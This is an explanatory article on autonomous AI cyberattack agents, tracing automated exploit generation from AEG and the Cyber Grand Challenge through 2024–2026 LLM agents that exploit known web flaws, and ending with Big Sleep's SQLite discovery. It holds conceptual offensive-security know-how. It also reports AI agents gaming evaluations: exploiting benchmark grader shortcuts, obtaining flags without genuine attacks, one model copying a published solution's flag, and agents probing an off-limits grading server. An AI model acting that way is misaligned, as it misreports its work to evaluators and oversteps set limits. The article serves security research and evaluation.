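# Autonomous AI cyberattack agents: joining the discovery of software flaws to their exploitation

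## Flaws, exploits and what machines could do before 2024

Autonomous AI cyberattack agents are programs that break into computer systems without a person directing each step. Those that appeared from 2024 on are built on a large language model, the kind that powers chatbots, connected to tools that let it read code, run programs and send network traffic. Some turn a software flaw that someone else has described into a working attack. Others search code for unreported flaws. Researchers at first built and tested these two abilities separately, and much of what was new between 2024 and the end of 2026 came from joining them in one system.

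### One flaw, from mistake to attack

Suppose a few thousand clinics run the same booking program, which patients reach over the internet. The program sets aside room for 64 characters when a patient types in a name, but the programmer forgot to check that the name fits. That missing check is a *vulnerability*, or flaw: a mistake that lets someone make software do something it should not. A name of 5,000 characters spills over into neighbouring memory and crashes the program. An input like that is a *proof of concept*, which shows that the vulnerability is real but gains the sender nothing. An *exploit* is an input or program that uses the vulnerability to gain something, such as a name crafted to give the sender control of the clinic's machine.

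As long as the program's maintainers don't know about the missing check, it is a *zero-day*. No fix exists, so even a clinic that installs every update on the day of release is exposed. When a researcher reports the flaw, the maintainers release a corrected version, and the flaw gets a CVE record, an entry in the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. It is now an *N-day*, which is public and fixable but still present at every clinic that has not updated. The *patch gap* is the time between a fix becoming visible and its installation on the machines that need it.

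Turning a flaw into an exploit is often the hard part, and sometimes it is impossible. *AEG* (Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a program that copies a 12-byte buffer into a 10-byte one. The code is plainly wrong, but modern compilers would round both buffers up to 16 bytes, so the two extra bytes land in padding and an attacker gains nothing.

An *LLM agent* is a large language model that runs tools in a loop, using the results to choose its next step. Given the booking program, it might open the source code, find the name field, send a long name to a test copy, read the crash report and try something else. The software around the model, called its *scaffold*, supplies the tools, divides the work and checks the output. It often checks claimed memory errors automatically with a *sanitizer*, a special build of the program that reports such errors the moment they happen.

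### The attack chain and its arithmetic

To attack the clinics, someone has to choose a target, find a flaw in the software it runs, confirm the flaw, write an exploit, deliver it, and then act inside the network, for instance by copying patient records. These steps form the *attack chain*.

An agent that can only exploit flaws described by others is harmless to a clinic that installs updates promptly. If an agent can only find flaws, an attacker still needs a skilled person to turn its reports into exploits. A system that does both needs neither the published description nor the skilled person, and it threatens even fully updated machines. Combining the two abilities might make attacks faster, cheaper or more common, or some other step in the chain might still limit them.

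A little arithmetic helps with that question. If the steps succeed with chances $p_1$ to $p_k$, each counted given that the earlier steps succeeded, the whole chain succeeds with chance

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k$$

If an attack has five steps and each succeeds with probability 0.8, the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.33. At 0.95 per step, that rises to 0.77, so fairly modest gains at each step make a system much more dangerous. One unreliable step also limits the whole attack. If four steps always succeed and the fifth succeeds with probability 0.05, the attack succeeds with probability 0.05.

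Repetition works the other way. With $n$ independent tries, each succeeding with chance $p$, at least one succeeds with chance

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

A method that works one time in a hundred has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 tries. A computer can easily make 300 tries.

This second formula helps only someone who can tell with little effort which tries succeeded. Three hundred tries at 1% produce about three successes and 297 failures. If an expert needs an hour to judge each result, checking them all takes 300 hours, and most of the benefit of automation is lost. If the sanitizer checks them instead, the failures use only computing time. The check must also be strict, because one that wrongly passes 5% of failures would let through about 15 false alarms alongside the three real results.

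Checks between the steps help even more than a check at the end. In the five-step example, where each step succeeds with probability 0.8, running the whole chain three times gives about a 0.70 chance of at least one success. Allowing up to three tries at each step, with a reliable signal for when to move on, raises the chance of success to $1 - 0.2^3 = 0.992$ for each step and 0.96 for the chain.

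Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Three hundred runs of one model share the same training and probably the same blind spots. Suppose the model has no chance against half the programs in some collection, while each try on the other half works with chance 0.02. The average is still 0.01, but 300 tries per program will now succeed on only about half the programs instead of 95% of them. Attempts on a live target aren't independent either, because a failed one may crash the booking page or alert the clinic's staff, which changes the conditions for the next. An attacker who practises on a private copy of the software avoids this problem, so repetition helps most with finding a flaw and writing the exploit, and least with delivery and whatever comes after it.

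### Levels of autonomy and grades of evidence

Vendors, researchers and journalists all use "autonomous" loosely. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a November 2026 survey from the US standards institute NIST and universities in Grenoble and Maryland, propose a scale modelled on the levels of driving automation. What defines each level is the work left to a person:

- A0: the system contributes nothing to the task.
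- A1: it advises a person, who performs every action.
- A2: it carries out specific steps that a person lays down.
- A3: it plans and runs the task itself, but a person still prepares each target or steps in when it gets stuck.
- A4: it completes the task on a given target unaided.
- A5: it also chooses its own targets, works across many of them over long periods and recovers from its own failures.

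Having a person check the results afterwards does not lower the level. But a level counts only if the results are good enough, which the survey rates on a second scale. At C0, most results do not hold up and the level is void. At C1, most hold up. At C2, they hold up as often as an expert's, or about nine times in ten where nobody has published an expert rate. At C3, they are of expert quality on code that experts and fuzzers had already examined for years. This scale measures precision, the share of reported flaws that are real. It leaves out the flaws a system misses because nobody knows how many flaws real software contains.

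The evidence grades show who vouches for a result. E1 means only the organisation that built the system reports it. E2 adds details that outsiders can check, such as named targets, advisories or logs. E3 means an independent party has confirmed it. Results from benchmarks and competitions, which use specially prepared targets, count only as supporting evidence.

The scale has a large gap for judging attacks because it ends at proof that a flaw is real. A working exploit counts as proof, but delivery and intrusion are out of scope, so an A4 rating on the booking program would not show whether the agent could reach a patient's records. The ratings also involve a fair amount of judgement. AI agents drafted them from a corpus of more than 50,000 sources, and when two authors scored the 16 most recent ratings themselves, they agreed with the agents on the autonomy level of only 10. After the authors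 spelled out their rules and the agents rescored everything, agreement rose to 15 of 16. The two authors agreed with each other on 88% of the levels that both had rated. A one-level difference between two systems is probably within the range of reasonable disagreement.

### Fuzzers and solvers

Machines were finding software flaws long before language models existed. The main tool was the *fuzzer*, a program that feeds software huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. Purely random inputs are ineffective against most programs, so the successful fuzzers are evolutionary. *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018) explains that American Fuzzy Lop detects when an input triggers new functionality inside the program and then mutates that input further. The fuzzer works without a description of the input the program expects, and more hardware lets it make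 more attempts. Google has run fuzzers continuously on widely used open-source projects since 2016 through its OSS-Fuzz service. Fuzzing suits the repetition formula very well because a crash shows that an attempt has worked. But fuzzing produces at best a proof of concept, and somebody still has to write the exploit.

Fuzzers also get stuck at branches that very few inputs can enter. If the booking program enters a branch only when a four-byte field holds one exact value, a random guess has a chance of about 1 in 4.3 billion. *Symbolic execution* finds such values by algebra. The literature review *Automated Exploit and Security Test Generation* (2025) describes the standard form as executing the program symbolically instead of running it. The input stays an unknown, like $x$ in an equation, and every branch adds a condition on it. A constraint solver then looks for a value that satisfies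 all the conditions along one path. For the four-byte field, the condition is a single easy equation. Concolic execution, a variant, also runs the program on real inputs to guide the search. Symbolic execution struggles when a program has too many paths. Thirty yes-or-no branches in a row make more than a billion, and loops can make the number infinite.

Avgerinos and the other authors of *AEG*, all at Carnegie Mellon University, used this algebra to write exploits. They treated an exploit as an input $\varepsilon$ that satisfies two conditions at once:

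$$\Pi_{\text{bug}}(\varepsilon) \wedge \Pi_{\text{exploit}}(\varepsilon) = \text{true}$$

The first condition holds when the input makes the program break a safety rule, for example by writing outside the memory set aside for it. The second holds when the input also gives the attacker control. An input that meets only the first is a proof of concept. The system searched the source code for a path to a memory error, ran the compiled program to learn how it laid out its memory, and then used a solver to find an input that met both conditions. Finally, it ran the program on that input to check that a command shell opened. If the solver found no answer, the system went on to the next flaw.

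To limit the number of paths, the researchers added a third condition, $\Pi_{\text{prec}}$, which took little computation to work out beforehand. It let the search skip, for instance, every input too short to overflow anything. The search misses nothing as long as every real exploit meets this condition, but the researchers sometimes made it stricter and accepted that they would miss a few. The pruning made a large difference. KLEE, then a leading tool for symbolic execution, found only one of the bugs that the new system exploited.

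The system produced 16 working exploits from 14 open-source projects, including two for previously unknown flaws, or zero-days. One target, a wireless utility of about 3,400 lines, took less than a second. So a machine had found and exploited zero-days by itself in 2011. But it needed the source code, and Avgerinos and colleagues did not try to beat two common defences, which randomise where things sit in memory and prevent data from being run as code.

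The same group then built Mayhem, which worked on compiled programs without their source. Its first published version could construct only two kinds of exploit, according to the *Survey of Automated Vulnerability Detection and Exploit Generation Techniques* (2017). David Brumley, one of the 2011 authors, describes a scan of 37,391 programs from the Debian version of Linux in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (2018). Mayhem produced 2.6 million crashes, which came down to 13,875 new bugs, and from these it made 250 exploits that opened a shell. Brumley puts the cost at 28 cents per bug and $21 per exploit. Fewer than two bugs in a hundred became exploits, which suggests how much harder it was to exploit bugs than to find them, even for a system designed to do both. Other groups went on to build tools for harder kinds of memory error. *Detecting Exploit Primitives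 Automatically for Heap Vulnerabilities on Binary Programs* (2022) lists several, including Revery, for flaws in the heap, the memory that a program allocates as it runs.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, turned this line of work into a contest. More than 100 teams entered, and seven reached the final in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016, according to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge* page. Each team had to build a machine that would find flaws in programs it had never seen, exploit them in its rivals' copies and patch its own.

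In the qualifying round, a crash was enough to count as an exploit. Mechanical Phish, the entry from a group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, crashed 42 of roughly 130 programs and protected 49 from crashing. The final required real exploits. Each machine ran on 64 air-gapped servers for about ten hours, and its makers could not intervene. Machines were scored on security, but they also lost points if a patch broke a program or slowed it down. The organisers gave each machine's patches to its opponents to study. Each machine therefore had to weigh the risk of an attack against the drawbacks of patching. Mayhem might leave a flawed program in service if the patch would slow it by more than 5%, unless an attack seemed likely.

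Mayhem won the $2 million first prize and Mechanical Phish came third. By Brumley's count, fuzzing uncovered 67% of Mayhem's bugs and symbolic execution 33%, but the two often worked together, with the symbolic executor reaching a promising part of the code and the fuzzer taking over. The machines did not learn as they went, and Computerworld noted that they applied preset policies. By the wording of the 2026 scale, they would still rate A4 for finding, proving and patching flaws, though only on targets built for a contest.

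Mayhem then became the first machine invited to the Capture the Flag tournament at the hacker convention DEF CON (DARPA, 2016). Playing against human teams, it finished last of 15, with 72,047 points to the winners' 113,555, although it was ahead of some teams for two of the three days. Brumley, who also coached the winning human team, recalls a line of code that its members suspected was flawed but could not exploit. Mayhem exploited it in a fraction of a second because it could keep track of more branches and program state than any person could hold in mind. However, it looked only for the kinds of flaw that people had programmed it to look for.

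### Why this did not carry over to ordinary software

The contest programs ran on DECREE, an operating system DARPA built for the contest. It had seven system calls, which are the requests a program can make to the operating system. Linux has more than 300, as Shoshitaishvili and colleagues point out, and symbolic execution needs a model of what each call does. Ordinary server software also routinely uses threads, signals and shared memory, but DECREE had none of these, according to Trail of Bits' *Your tool works better than mine* (2016).

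The contest's flaws were also easier than real ones because the machines' builders knew that every program had at least one, roughly what sort it was, and that it would probably cause a crash. *Submitting a Challenge Binary*, Legitimate Business Syndicate's guidance for people writing contest programs, required each program to contain at least one hidden flaw that network input could reach. It called for traditional memory corruption and warned against programs so difficult that no competitor would make progress.

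Real software gives no such assurance. For example, the booking program might let any logged-in patient open another patient's record without crashing or breaking any memory rule. A standard fuzzer can still try many inputs quickly, but it has no way to check for this mistake, because recognising it requires knowing what the program is for.

The size of real programs and the defences built into them also limited these systems. Sean Heelan, who had worked on solver-based exploit generation since 2009, discusses the approach in the notes to his PhD thesis, *Greybox Automatic Exploit Generation for Heap Overflows in Language Interpreters*. He writes that it could work where protection was weak, as on cheap internet-connected devices, but that scaling it up to a web browser remained something of an open problem. Shoshitaishvili and the rest of the Mechanical Phish team compare the Cyber Grand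 Challenge with DARPA's first race for self-driving cars, which took place in a desert and produced prototypes that would have struggled in a city. DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge used real open-source projects, and by then the entrants had language models.

### Zero-days as a human trade

Finding and exploiting zero-days in well-defended software therefore remained work for specialists. The best figures on their work come from Ablon and Bogart's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They obtained records of 207 exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016, from a private research group they call BUSBY, whose customers included governments.

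BUSBY took a median of 22 days to turn a promising flaw into a fully working, reliable exploit. Almost a third of the exploits took a week or less, 10% took more than 90 days, and the slowest took 955. These times exclude finding the flaw, which people in the trade told Ablon and Bogart generally took longer. They also exclude failures, and 14% of the entries never got past a proof of concept. Some of the longest delays came from making exploits reliable. One exploit kept working in the laboratory and failing in the field, and some developers tested every combination of version and settings about a thousand times. Many exploits also chained several flaws together, so one unreliable step could make an otherwise good exploit fail, consistent with the product formula.

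The flaws stayed secret for an estimated average of 6.9 years between BUSBY's discovery and public disclosure by somebody else, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter were public within about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Many were still secret when the study ended, so the average depends on a statistical model that extrapolates by assuming a constant risk of discovery.

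Rediscovery was rare in a typical year, when outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the stockpile. This often-quoted figure is a median across yearly intervals, so a few years with many disclosures hardly move it. Over the whole 14 years, the share was about 40%. If the risk of disclosure is constant, an average life of 6.9 years implies that about 13% of flaws become public each year, more than twice the median. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* also raises the problem that public disclosure is only a stand-in for what most worries critics of keeping flaws secret, which is how often a rival secretly finds the same ones.

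Even at 13%, a flaw that one skilled group had found would most likely stay unknown to everyone else for years. A researcher who reports a flaw commonly gives the maintainer 90 days to release a fix before making the details public. Lbath and colleagues observe that this practice is based on the assumption that discovery is scarce, so nobody else is likely to find the same flaw in the meantime.

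## 2024: agents that exploited flaws described to them

BUSBY, the private group in RAND's study, had needed a median of 22 days to turn a promising flaw into a reliable exploit. In April 2024, four researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign gave language models a much easier version of that job, using flaws that other people had already found and described. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) reported that an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 could exploit 87% of the flaws with the descriptions and 7% without them. Newer models have long since overtaken these scores, but the gap is still informative because both scores come from the same agent, with and without someone else's discovery to start from.

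### Fifteen known flaws and a short program

All 15 flaws were N-days, which the paper calls "one-day vulnerabilities". Fourteen came from CVE records. The researchers used only open-source software, because vendors usually fix closed-source programs before publishing a flaw, and the old version is then hard to get. They also dropped every flaw they could not reproduce because a component was missing or the record was vague. The fifteenth flaw, ACIDRain, came from an academic paper on online shops whose databases mishandle simultaneous requests. Thieves once used a form of it to take $50 million from a cryptocurrency exchange.

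Most of the flaws were in web applications, with a few in Python packages and in software for running isolated programs. Eight of the 15 were rated "high" or "critical" in severity. Eleven became public after GPT-4's training data ended in November 2023, so the model could not have memorised them.

The agent was 91 lines of code. It consisted of the model, a detailed prompt, the CVE description and a set of tools: a web browser, a terminal, web search, a file editor and a code interpreter. It used ReAct, a form of the basic agent loop, with no separate planner or helper agents. The researchers ran it five times on each flaw, in sandboxed copies of the software, and judged by hand whether each run had succeeded.

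GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws at least once in five tries. It succeeded in 40% of individual tries, or about 30 of 75. It failed on one flaw because it could not navigate the site's menus, which depended on JavaScript. The other flaw it failed to exploit had a detailed description in Chinese, which may have confused the agent, which was prompted in English.

GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models exploited none of the flaws. ZAP and Metasploit, two widely used open-source security tools, also exploited none, although the researchers could not run them on several of the flaws. These tools get no descriptions of the flaws, so the fairer comparison is with GPT-4 without descriptions, which exploited one.

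Each run cost $3.52, nearly all of it for feeding web pages and terminal logs into the model. At a 40% success rate, that makes $8.80 per exploit. Fang and colleagues compare this with a rough estimate of $25 for a human expert, assuming half an hour of work at $50 an hour. If that estimate is about right, these flaws were much easier targets than the ones that kept BUSBY's developers busy for three weeks.

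### From 13 flaws to one

When the researchers removed the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one of the 15 flaws, down from 13. Chance is an unlikely explanation for a fall that large, even with so few flaws. The standard 95% intervals for the success rate are about 62% to 96% with descriptions and about 1% to 30% without them. But these intervals treat the flaws as a random sample, and the researchers picked flaws they could easily rebuild. The fall is therefore solid evidence about this agent on these targets, but the 87% success rate with descriptions is weak evidence about software in general.

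Fang and colleagues concluded that finding a vulnerability is harder than exploiting it. Their own breakdown is a bit more complicated. Without a description, GPT-4 still identified the right flaw in 5 of the 15 cases, but it exploited only one of those five. In terms of the product formula:

$$\frac{5}{15} \times \frac{1}{5} = \frac{1}{15}$$

Ten of the 14 failures therefore happened at the finding step and four after it, so finding was the larger unsolved part. If the descriptions had only identified which flaw to attack, GPT-4 should have exploited about four of the five flaws it found for itself, but it exploited only one. The descriptions must also have helped with the exploiting, perhaps by giving the mistake's location in the program or showing how an attacker could reach it.

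Without the description, the agent had more to find but took slightly fewer actions, an average of 21.3 compared with 24.3 when it had the description. Typically it listed several kinds of attack, chose one and tried variations on it, without going back to try another kind. The researchers suspected that this was partly because the model could hold only a limited amount of text at once, and they suggested adding a planner and specialised helpers.

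### Exploits that were already online

The security researcher Chris Rohlf offered another explanation for the fall. In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), he found public exploits for 11 of the flaws. Most were only a few lines long, and the US government's vulnerability database linked to them. The agent had web search, so it could have looked up an exploit and adapted it. Without the description, it would have had no way to look one up. On this reading, GPT-4 was good at crawling the web for existing pieces of code and joining them together.

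Rohlf gave GPT-4 only the CVE description of one of the flaws, with no web search, and it failed because the description lacked a detail that the public exploits supplied. One attempt on one flaw, without the agent's tools, is weak evidence. A proper test would have rerun the agent on all 15 flaws with their descriptions but no web search. Outsiders could not do that because Fang and colleagues had released neither their code nor their logs.

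The paper anticipates some of these objections. It says that OpenAI had asked the researchers not to publish their prompts, but that the researchers would share them on request. Rohlf thought the secrecy protected nobody, since attackers probably had similar tools already. On leaked answers, the paper points out that GPT-4 exploited 9 of the 11 flaws published after its training cutoff. This rules out memorized answers for those nine, but not answers found by searching.

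In an interview for IBM, Shanchieh Yang of the Rochester Institute of Technology wondered whether the study really involved no human intervention, and said language models were more like a co-pilot for hacking (Gregory, 2024). The paper describes an agent that acted by itself once started, on targets that people had chosen and set up.

Rohlf's objection matters little to a clinic running an outdated booking program, which is at risk whether the agent wrote its exploit or downloaded it. But the objection makes the study weak evidence that GPT-4 could write exploits from a description alone, and the study can't show how the agent would perform on a flaw with no published exploit.

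### A planner, a manager and six specialists

In June 2024 the same group, with one more author, built the planner and helpers, described in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024). The system used three layers of agents, all running on GPT-4. A planner explored the website and decided which kinds of flaw to look for and on which pages. A manager chose specialist agents, which formed the third layer, and collected their results. It then sent them back with better instructions or passed what they had learned to other specialists.

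There were six specialists. Four each handled one well-known class of web flaw: SQL injection, which lets text typed into a form reach the database as a command; cross-site scripting, which lets one visitor plant code that runs in another visitor's browser; cross-site request forgery, which misuses a logged-in visitor's browser to send requests; and server-side template injection, which gets a server to run text as part of a page template. The fifth operated the ZAP scanner, and the sixth was a generalist. The researchers gave the agents background reading on their subjects. A specialist could stop when it reached a dead end, because the layers above now handled going back and trying something else.

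The revised paper, which Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2026) presented under the same title at the EACL language-technology conference in March 2026, reports noticeably lower scores:

| | June 2024 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the test | 15 stated, 14 listed | 14 |
| Team, at least one success in five tries | 53% | 42% |
| Team, single tries | 33.3% | 18% |
| One agent without description, five tries | about 20% | about 21% |
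| One agent with description, five tries | about 74% | about 76% |
| Scanners | 0% | 0% |

The single-agent figures are calculated from ratios in the papers. The 2026 team exploited 6 of 14 flaws, while a lone agent exploited 3 without descriptions and 11 with them. The later version replaced two of the flaws with two rated critical and gave the SQL specialist sqlmap, a standard tool for automatically testing databases. The lower single-try rate was not entirely new, because the June paper's cost section had already used 18% to get $24.39 per exploit from $4.39 a run. At 33.3%, the same calculation would give about $13.

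A score of six out of 14 has a 95% confidence interval of about 21% to 67%, and the ranking of the team and the lone agent depends on three flaws. Zhu and colleagues' experiments with parts of the system removed are more persuasive. When they kept the specialists but called them at random, with no planner or manager, the five-try score fell to a sixth, or about one flaw. Replacing the specialists with a generic agent halved the score. Removing the reading material lowered it by a fifth, or about one flaw, which could easily be luck.

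MetaGPT, a general-purpose system of cooperating agents, exploited none of the flaws, so teamwork alone was not enough. The new team also exploited none when it ran on the open-weight models Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen 2.5 72B, which kept repeating the same wrong approach and more often refused to take part. OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 exploited 5 of the 14 flaws, one fewer than GPT-4. In 30% of its attempts, it copied commands from the background reading without adapting them to the target website. The scaffold seems to have suited GPT-4 in particular.

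The researchers in the team study also addressed the objection about exploits online by checking by hand that the agents did not look up the flaws through search engines or in other ways. They again withheld their code and prompts at OpenAI's request, and they acknowledged that their sample of open-source web flaws may be biased.

### Unknown to the agent, but public

Every flaw in the team study had a public CVE record, but the agents were not given the descriptions, and GPT-4's training data was too old to contain them. The study was therefore a *withheld-description test*, an evaluation on a publicly known flaw that nobody describes to the agent. Many papers call this the zero-day setting. Both versions of the study have "zero-day" in the title, which has misled people. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) incorrectly says that the team exploited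 "unpublished, previously unknown vulnerabilities".

Such a test differs from finding a new flaw in unfamiliar code in several ways. Every target contained an exploitable flaw, as in the Cyber Grand Challenge, and the researchers had exploited each one themselves. An agent pointed at an arbitrary program may use its whole budget on software with no flaw to find. Because every target was flawed, the test also could not measure how often an agent wrongly reports a flaw in sound software. Finally, the researchers could grade each run by comparing the log with the known answer. A new flaw has no known answer to compare against, so someone has to verify that it is real.

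The agents also had a good deal of help. They attacked running websites of modest size, and the team included specialists prepared for the most common types of flaw. The prompts in the 2026 version included information needed for each attack, such as a user account. The team did badly when a flaw was hidden. It failed on alf.io, a ticketing system, because the weak point was at an address that did not appear on the website, and on another program partly because the relevant page had no visible input fields. Later in 2024, Google's Big Sleep agent took on a different task, searching the source code of a large, well-tested project.

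The results matter even though the classes of flaw were already known. Zhu and colleagues distinguish a class of flaw from an instance of it, and most new flaws are new instances of old classes. An agent that reliably found such instances would be finding zero-days in the full sense. Zhu and colleagues give the example of server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests on the attacker's behalf. Researchers had described this class by 2011, yet a new instance of it played a part in the 2021 attacks involving Microsoft's Exchange mail software.

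The logs contain one possible example of this. On one target, the cross-site scripting specialist stopped too early in its first run. In its second, it exploited a flaw of the right class, but not the one in the CVE record. In its third, it reached the listed flaw. If nobody had reported the other flaw before, the agent had discovered a new one. But the study was counting listed flaws, and one incident on a small website is weak evidence.

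### A larger test with stricter grading

In 2025, many of the same researchers addressed the objection about small samples more fully with a benchmark nearly three times the size. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 flaws in open-source web applications, taken from CVE records published between May 1 and June 14, 2024. All were rated at least 9 out of 10 for severity. Rebuilding each application and reproducing its exploit took 5 to 24 hours of human work.

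The researchers wrote a grader that ran beside each application and checked for eight kinds of damage, instead of reading logs. These included making the site unresponsive, reading or changing its database and logging in as the administrator, and any one was enough to pass. This test is closer to what an attacker cares about, but an agent can pass it without finding the intended flaw. One general-purpose agent, AutoGPT, did better without descriptions of the flaws than with them, because it sometimes came across an easier flaw than the listed one. On a payroll program, for example, it got in through the login form, while the listed flaw was on another page.

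All the agents ran on GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model than the one in the team study, with up to 30 steps per task. The paper is inconsistent about the best score. Its introduction gives 13% in five tries with descriptions, while its results section gives 13% without them and 25% with them. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a later paper on attack agents, lists 10% and 12.5% for the original benchmark, which would be four and five flaws out of 40. All these figures are well below the 87% and 42% of the earlier studies. The drop shows how little the earlier scores carried over to other web applications, but it doesn't prove that they were inflated, because the flaws, models and limits all differed.

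The team of specialists also took part, and much of its success came from sqlmap. Of its successful attacks without a description of the flaw, 68% involved reading the database, the kind of attack that sqlmap automates. The model decided where and when to use such conventional software, and sometimes chose badly. In one case sqlmap had already confirmed the flaw when the supervising agent told the specialist to continue without it, and 12 attempts failed before the team used it again. Other common failures were exploring too little and focusing on the wrong target, including the grading server, which the rules put off limits.

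The grader also had gaps. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, a post about a revised release, describes two fixes that stopped agents from reaching the goals through shortcuts, and both lowered success rates. The developers had worked through a checklist from *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025). Version 2.1 then tightened one goal by requiring the agent to run code on the server rather than just upload a file.

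Even so, scores on the original version rose steeply. *CyberEvolver* lists 90% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. That run used version 1.0, so shortcuts may account for part of the score. By then, BountyBench and CyberGym had begun to test whether agents could find and exploit flaws in harder material. By June, Anthropic was reporting working exploits built from recent Firefox patches.

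### Flags without attacks

Rohlf asked whether the 2024 agent had worked out its exploits or found them. The same question applies to any test that looks only at the final result. Milner, Shao and colleagues examined it on a large scale in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (August 2026), using capture-the-flag puzzles, where a competitor proves success by submitting a secret string, the flag. They ran six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, on 240 challenges from four established benchmarks. For each run, they traced where the flag first appeared and checked whether an actual attack on the target had come before it.

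The 1,435 attempts produced 1,056 flags. The agents obtained 72.9% of these by executing an attack. They derived another 10.9% through reasoning that human reviewers confirmed, without an observable attack. The remaining 171 flags (16.2%) were supported by neither an executed attack nor confirmed reasoning. When the researchers counted only executed attacks, each model's score fell by between 17.4% and 22.6%, and the ranking of the models changed.

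Looked-up and remembered answers accounted for only 17 of the unsupported flags, compared with 151 that the agent could read without exploiting any flaw. In one of the 17 cases, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach its target. It found the organisers' published solution online and submitted the flag printed there.

These proportions come partly from AI judges, which labelled the steps in each log. Security researchers who rechecked a sample of 92 cases agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that an attack was genuine and 86.7% of the verdicts that none had been demonstrated. The share of looked-up answers probably depends a lot on the test. Milner and colleagues cite another 2026 benchmark, CTFusion, in which adding web search raised an agent's score from 12.6% to 24.1%, and several of the flags came from public solutions. Answers would have been especially easy to look up in the 2024 study, because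 its agent received a CVE description for each flaw and most of the flaws' database entries linked to an exploit. The agent's logs could show how many of its 13 successes began with a download, but Fang and colleagues never published them.

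## Late 2024 to 2025: agents that found new flaws in code

The agents that exploited known flaws in 2024 mostly attacked small websites, and researchers had made sure that each site was vulnerable. In late 2024 and 2025, other agents searched ordinary software, such as database engines and phone apps, and found flaws that nobody had reported. Most of the people who built these agents wanted the flaws fixed, so they counted how many real flaws an agent found and how many false alarms it raised.

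### How an agent searches code

An early design, Naptime, came from Glazunov and Brand (2024) of Project Zero, the Google team that hunts for zero-days in widely used software. They chose the name because the agent might let them nap while it worked. The agent has four tools. A code browser shows any function and lists the places that use it. A Python interpreter does exact arithmetic and builds complicated inputs. A debugger runs the program on an input and can pause it to show its memory. The agent uses the last tool to end the run, either giving up or claiming success, and a separate controller then checks whether the program really crashed.

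Given the booking program, such an agent might notice the missing length check and guess that a long name will overflow the buffer. It then runs the program with a long name. If nothing happens, the debugger may show that an earlier function cuts every name to 60 characters, so the agent drops the idea or looks for another route to the same code. If the program crashes, the agent reports the input.

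Glazunov and Brand tested Naptime on CyberSecEval 2, Meta's set of small flawed programs. In Meta's test, a model saw the source code and had to give one input immediately, with no reasoning and no tools. Under those rules, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.05 out of 1 on buffer overflows. With Naptime, it scored 0.71 in a single run and 1.00 with 20 runs.

The source of the gain is clearer in the harder programs, where Naptime helped mainly when runs were repeated. After Glazunov and Brand removed an unintended shortcut from some of these programs, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.26 with one immediate answer and 0.32 with one Naptime run. With 20 tries, it scored 0.32 with immediate answers and 0.55 with Naptime. The immediate answers had stopped improving by the tenth try, probably because they were too similar. Runs with tools could go in different directions, so repeating them helped more.

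### What a sanitizer can confirm

Unlike a fuzzer, an agent can use its understanding of the code to choose inputs. If a branch runs only for one exact value, the agent can often find that value in the source and supply it. It can also work out that an input must be a valid PDF or that the program will decompress it first. But the agent may misread the code, so it needs a check that doesn't depend on its own judgement.

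Such a check exists for memory errors. Naptime used a common sanitizer called AddressSanitizer. Reading or writing outside the memory set aside is almost always a mistake, whatever the program is for, so the same sanitizer works for databases and video players. Glazunov and Brand think this is a large part of why fuzzers became much more popular than static analysers, tools that scan code for suspicious patterns without running it. A fuzzer produces an input that crashes the program, whereas somebody still has to investigate a static analyser's warning.

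Logic errors have no equivalent of the sanitizer. When a booking program shows one patient another's record, the sanitizer reports nothing, and the rule the program broke may not appear anywhere in the code. A tester could write a check for that rule, but it would not catch a flaw that lets a shop's customers set their own prices.

### Big Sleep and the SQLite flaw

Naptime grew into Big Sleep, a joint project of Project Zero and Google DeepMind. In autumn 2024 the team tried the agent, running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, on SQLite, a database engine built into many phones and browsers. To narrow the search, the team gave it recent changes to the code and asked whether related problems remained (Google Project Zero, 2024). Human researchers often work this way, because a programmer who made a mistake once may have made it again nearby.

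SQLite numbers the columns of a table from zero and uses −1 as a special marker for a row's internal number. One function did not allow for the marker and could write to a position before the start of a small array. The agent at first vaguely suspected a different function, and its first test failed because it needed a missing component. It switched to a built-in component, and the program eventually crashed in a function the agent had not been examining. The agent described the cause precisely only after the crash. The team reported the flaw in early October, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before any official release contained it.

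Google Project Zero believed Big Sleep's discovery in SQLite was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software. A system in the August 2024 semifinal of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge had already found a less serious bug in SQLite, which gave the Big Sleep team the idea of testing its agent there.

Fuzzers had run on SQLite for years but missed this flaw, mainly because of how people had set them up. One standard setup left out the affected component, and another used an older copy of the function. The team then ran the fuzzer American Fuzzy Lop on the right version for 150 CPU-hours and still found nothing. Favoring inputs that reached new code did little to help find this flaw, and the fuzzer needed to start from an example very close to the crashing input.

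That comparison slightly favours the agent, since American Fuzzy Lop is badly suited to database queries. Most random changes to a query make it invalid. The team thought a fuzzer built for the target would probably be at least as effective as the agent. It did not publish how many code changes the agent had reviewed without finding anything, so the agent's success rate is unknown.

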